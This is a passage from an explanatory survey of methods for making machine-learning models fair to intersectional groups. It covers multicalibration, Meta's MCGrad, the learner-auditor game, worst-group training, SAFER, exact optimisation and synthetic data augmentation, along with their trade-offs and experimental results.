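The loop found older women even though they were not in the family of groups, because the first correction had given women and men different scores. In other cases it can miss such a combination. If the actual rates were 30% for younger men and older women and 10% for younger women and older men, each of the four listed groups would average 20% and the loop would change nothing. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* describes the same cancellation, and adding the combinations to the family fixes it.

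Corrections like these can matter a great deal when a threshold decides who gets help. If the hospital offers extra care to patients with a predicted risk of at least 30%, no older woman qualifies under the original scores. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) makes the same point about the commercial health score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Its calibration differed by race, so access to care could differ too. But multicalibration does not make outcomes easier to predict. The average squared error for older women falls only from 0.28 to 0.24, and the remaining error comes from noise in the outcomes.

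The developer also has to know the relevant attributes of every new person, because the correction depends on them. In the EU, this may be hard to reconcile with Article 4a, which requires organisations to delete sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

### Multicalibration at Meta

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies made little use of multicalibration partly because earlier methods required developers to define each group by hand. The program it presents needs only a list of attributes. In each round, it fits decision trees to the remaining errors, using the model's current prediction as one of the inputs. A branch of a tree can therefore pick out both a group and a score range, such as women over 65 with scores above 25%. The corrected predictions become an input to the next round, and the program stops when another round would increase the average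 loss on held-out data.

MCGrad also has a kind of minimum group size. It adds up p(1 − p) over the people in a branch, where p is each person's predicted risk, and does not create branches whose total is too small. The total is 25 for 100 people with a predicted risk of 50%, or for about 2,500 people with a predicted risk of 1%. Without this rule, the program could lower the predicted risk for a branch to nearly zero just because nobody in a small sample had the outcome.

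Meta runs MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, which adjusts all scores with a single curve, on 24 of 27 models. On another internal platform with more than 120 models, it reduced average loss for 88.7% of them. These results are impressive for a fairness method, since developers often expect such methods to make a model worse. However, the production figures measure overall performance, not how much the worst-served groups gained, and a rule that uses average loss to decide when to stop could accept a round that harms a small group.

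### The learner-and-auditor game

Multicalibration makes risk scores accurate within groups, which does not equalise error rates. To limit gaps in false positive rates, Kearns and colleagues retrain the model in a game between two programs, a Learner that chooses models and an Auditor that looks for unfairly treated groups. In the version they tested, each round goes as follows:

1. The Learner picks the model with the lowest total of prediction error and penalties, based on the groups the Auditor has named so far.
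2. The Auditor examines the average behaviour of all the Learner's models and finds the group with the largest gap in false positive rates, weighted by size. If the gap exceeds the limit γ, it adds a penalty for that group.

The result is the whole collection of models, and the developer draws one at random for each decision. Two people with identical records can therefore get different answers, which may be hard to justify to the one who was refused.

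The penalty changes how much each mistake adds to the Learner's loss. If a group has too many false positives, wrongly flagging another person adds more to the loss when that person is in the group and less when they are outside it. When the penalty is heavy enough, wrongly flagging people outside the group lowers the loss. The game can thus close a gap by treating other people worse, without helping the group the evaluator set out to help.

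Kearns and colleagues prove that a more elaborate version of the game comes within any chosen margin ν of the lowest error possible under the fairness limit, and exceeds the limit by at most a multiple of ν. The proof assumes that both programs solve their learning problems perfectly. This version takes 4√n·ln(2/δ)/ν⁴ rounds, where n is the number of cases and δ is the chance of failure. With 1,994 cases, a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, it takes about 105 million rounds. The simpler version converges eventually, but has no such bound on the number of rounds.

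They tested the simpler version on 1,994 American communities, predicting which were in the top 30% for violent crime. The 18 protected attributes mostly described the racial make-up of residents and police and the incomes of different racial groups, so a "group" here is a set of communities, not of people. The Learner used all 122 features. Most runs had roughly settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds.

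Predicting low crime everywhere would be wrong 30% of the time. The game produced models ranging from an error rate of about 12% with an unfairness score of 0.025 to an error rate of about 21% with a score of zero. A score of 0.025 could mean that a group of low-crime communities making up 10% of the data had a false positive rate 25 percentage points from the average. Reducing the score to zero meant misclassifying about 180 more communities, a large increase. Even then, some unfairness may remain, because the Auditor searched with linear regression, which can miss violations. Kearns and colleagues also trained and evaluated the models on the same communities, so the figures do not show whether the fairness would carry over to new ones.

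### Training without group labels

The Auditor needs the protected attributes of everyone in the training data. Hashimoto and colleagues developed their upper limit on group losses, which requires no attributes, for services that do not record them and that lose the users they serve badly. Minimising average loss in such a service can make a small group even smaller.

For example, suppose a service has to choose one setting between 0 and 1. The ideal setting is 0 for 800 majority users and 1 for 200 minority users. Each user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and their ideal, and the fraction of each group that leaves after each round equals that group's loss. The setting with the lowest average loss is 0.2, the minority's share of users. Majority users then have a loss of 0.04 and minority users 0.64, so 768 majority users and 72 minority users remain. The best setting for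 the remaining users is 0.086, and after a second round only 12 minority users are left.

Training for the worst-served group would give 0.5, where everyone's loss is 0.25. After two rounds, 450 majority users and about 112 minority users remain, so the minority keeps its 20% share. But the service has 562 users instead of 774, so a company that cares only about its total number of users would have no reason to switch.

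Hashimoto and colleagues prove that repeated training on average loss can make an initially fair model unfair. They instead minimise an upper bound on the worst-served group's loss, which concentrates training on the people with the highest losses. In their test, minority users were more satisfied with text-completion software trained this way.

The weakness of this method is that it also gives extra weight to people whose loss is high because of bad luck or a wrong label. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong reduce this problem by minimising the worst-case subpopulation performance W(α), which averages over people with similar core attributes. They assume that conditional risk changes gradually as the attributes change, so their method can spread one person's high loss over similar people, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them. This mostly removes the effect of an isolated high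 loss but preserves the weight of a cluster of high losses.

This protection takes a lot of computation and data. The calculation has a variable for each pair of training cases, or 25 million for a dataset of 5,000, and the amount of data it needs grows quickly with the number of core attributes. Average performance usually gets worse as well. In the example of the service, the average loss is 0.25 with this protection, compared with 0.16 in the first round.

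### Networks that fit every training example

Worst-case training also helps much less when a neural network is large enough to fit all its training data. Suppose the loss is zero on each of 10,000 training cases. The average loss is then zero overall, within any group and under any reweighting, so the network is already optimal under both the ordinary objective and the worst-case one. On new data it might still err on 5% of the majority and 30% of a minority. This gap arises because the network generalises less well to the minority, and it can't be detected from the training losses.

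A developer can keep some of the training losses above zero by stopping training early or penalising complexity more strongly. The worst-case objective then still has losses to reduce, but the model fits everyone less well. Otherwise the developer has to measure each group's loss on held-out data, which works only if that data includes enough people from the group.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

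Large experiments have found ordinary training hard to beat. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, the 2021 study of patient subpopulations, used five prediction tasks from three collections of hospital records to compare ordinary training with separate models for each group, training on equal numbers of cases from each group, choosing among models by their worst group's results, and several kinds of worst-case training. With few exceptions, none of the alternatives improved results overall, for the worst-off group or for any other group.

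The exceptions were small. For predicting deaths in hospital, balancing the data reduced the calibration error for Black patients from about 0.0065 to 0.003. Choosing models by the worst group's AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but did not raise the worst group's. When the groups were age bands, worst-case training made results worse, especially for younger patients. The study recommends collecting data that adds cases from a group or makes its outcomes less noisy. Because it defined groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity separately, it does not show whether these methods help people with a particular combination of traits.

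Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, found a clearer pattern by training over 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They distinguished four ways in which training data can mislead a model about a group:

- A spurious correlation links a feature to the answer in training but not in use, as the chest drains did.
- Class imbalance means that some answers are rare, such as an uncommon disease.
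- Attribute imbalance means that some kinds of people or images are rare.
- Attribute generalisation is needed when a kind of person or image is missing from the training data altogether.

When nobody had recorded the groups, the specialised algorithms improved the worst group's accuracy only for spurious correlations and class imbalance. They did not help with attribute imbalance, which is usually the problem when an intersectional group is rare.

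Many algorithms are said not to need group labels in training, but developers still use the labels to choose the best version of the trained model. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing by average accuracy instead lowered accuracy for the worst group by over 20 percentage points. They found that choosing by accuracy on the worst class, meaning the answer the model gets wrong most often, works nearly as well as using group labels. They also warn that higher worst-group accuracy can come with lower precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

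### Penalising only the gaps that chance cannot explain

Fairness penalties can damage a model partly because they act on chance differences between small groups. To address this, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces a training method called SAFER, which mainly penalises the part of a gap that exceeds its margin of error. For a group with a 12-point gap, the excess is 3 points if the margin is 9 and zero if the margin is 15. SAFER holds the margin fixed while calculating each training step, so that the model cannot reduce the penalty by making the estimate less certain. It also applies a weak second penalty to all gaps, because training otherwise tends to stall as a gap approaches its margin.

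The benefit is clearest on a German credit dataset with 500 training cases and 32 intersectional groups, where almost no gap was statistically significant. With a strong penalty, SAFER kept the loss close to the 0.53 of ordinary training. A version without the significance threshold reached 0.69, the same loss as a model that gives everyone a 50% risk.

When each method had to halve the measured unfairness of ordinary training, SAFER had the lowest loss on all five datasets. It beat a similar penalty that ignores uncertainty by 0.383 to 0.411 on income data, but by less than 0.01 on the other four datasets. The comparison also favours SAFER somewhat, because it measured unfairness as the excess that SAFER is designed to reduce.

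However, SAFER can leave a real gap in a small group uncorrected. In the German data, the average group had about 11 creditworthy people, so a gap in their approval rates had to reach roughly 30 percentage points before it counted. This resembles the lower standard for small, disadvantaged groups that Himmelreich and colleagues object to. SAFER prevents a developer from damaging a model to fix gaps that may not exist, but it does not replace collecting more data on small groups.

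### Exact optimisation over intersections

The Auditor in Kearns and colleagues' game can also miss the worst violation. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, replace it with a solver that, given enough time, can prove it has found the most unfair group. They also use the solver to train the model, repeatedly solving for a model, searching for a group whose unfairness exceeds the limit, and adding a constraint for that group.

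The number of constraints stays small because fixing the worst groups usually brings the others within the limit. On five sets of Californian census records, one of which allowed 56 million groups, the solver never needed more than 47 constraints. The resulting models lost little accuracy. They kept almost exactly to the limit on the training data, and their violations on new data were mostly below 1.5 times the limit. The solver also found many more unfair groups than the original Auditor, so a model that passes the older audit may still exceed the limit.

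Exact optimisation is slow. Němeček and colleagues used simple linear models and 10,000 training cases, and still stopped it after four hours. The guarantee also leaves out small groups, because the unfairness score is weighted by group size. On four of the datasets, the limit on this score was 0.01, so a group with fewer than 100 members whose true answer is no could never exceed it.

### Writing new examples for discovered slices

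*AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) addresses the shortage of data without using group labels. The method clusters training texts by meaning and by the model's current predictions. Within each cluster, it finds labels that are rarer than in the dataset as a whole, takes the examples of those labels with the highest loss, and has a language model write new versions of them. A filter favours versions that differ in wording but receive a similar prediction. The developer then continues training on the enlarged dataset. The whole process runs for eight rounds.

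Rao and colleagues compared AIA² with up to seven other methods, using recorded groups only to measure the results. The table gives the worst-served group's accuracy for the first three datasets and its F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, for the last two. They trained the language models DeBERTa and ModernBERT for the tasks.

| Dataset | DeBERTa: best rival | DeBERTa: AIA² | ModernBERT: best rival | ModernBERT: AIA² |
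|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about disasters | 71.5 | 71.8 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| Business reviews | 79.4 | 80.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Hate speech | 56.7 | 57.7 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| Security documents | 60.1 | 60.5 | 43.3 | 43.6 |
| Texts from five specialist fields | 62.5 | 63.8 | 57.3 | 59.1 |

With DeBERTa, AIA² has the best score on every dataset, by up to 1.5 points. With ModernBERT, it has no advantage on the three classification tasks. The comparison also leaves out ordinary training, which was hard to beat in the hospital study. The new examples do seem to help, though. When Rao and colleagues used exact copies of the old examples instead, the worst group's score fell by 1.0 to 2.3 points on four datasets and rose by 0.4 on the fifth.

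Developers should be careful about using this approach to predict medical or financial risks. It pushes the mix of labels in each cluster towards the overall mix, but a disease may really be rarer in one group than in another. Adding invented cases to the group where the disease is rarer would teach the model to overestimate that group's risk, and the developer would have to correct the scores afterwards.

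### Checking the repair

After any remedy, the evaluator has to measure the model's performance for the group again on new data, especially if the developer tried several remedies and kept the best.

The evaluator should also repeat the search, because another group may now be the worst served. In the earlier example with five combinations of attributes, cutting E's error rate from 30% to 10% lowers the error rate of the worst-served tenth of the population only from 25% to 20%, because that tenth now consists of people in D.

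A good score can also depend on conditions that may not last. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) examined a model that distinguishes water birds from land birds and was right about 92.0% of the water birds photographed on water. When he cut these birds out and pasted them onto new backgrounds, the model's accuracy was 93.2% on water and 40.6% on land. No search based on accuracy would have picked out this group as badly served, even though the model was relying on the water. A developer who suspects such a shortcut can test a repair better by changing only the suspected feature than by measuring accuracy again on similar cases.
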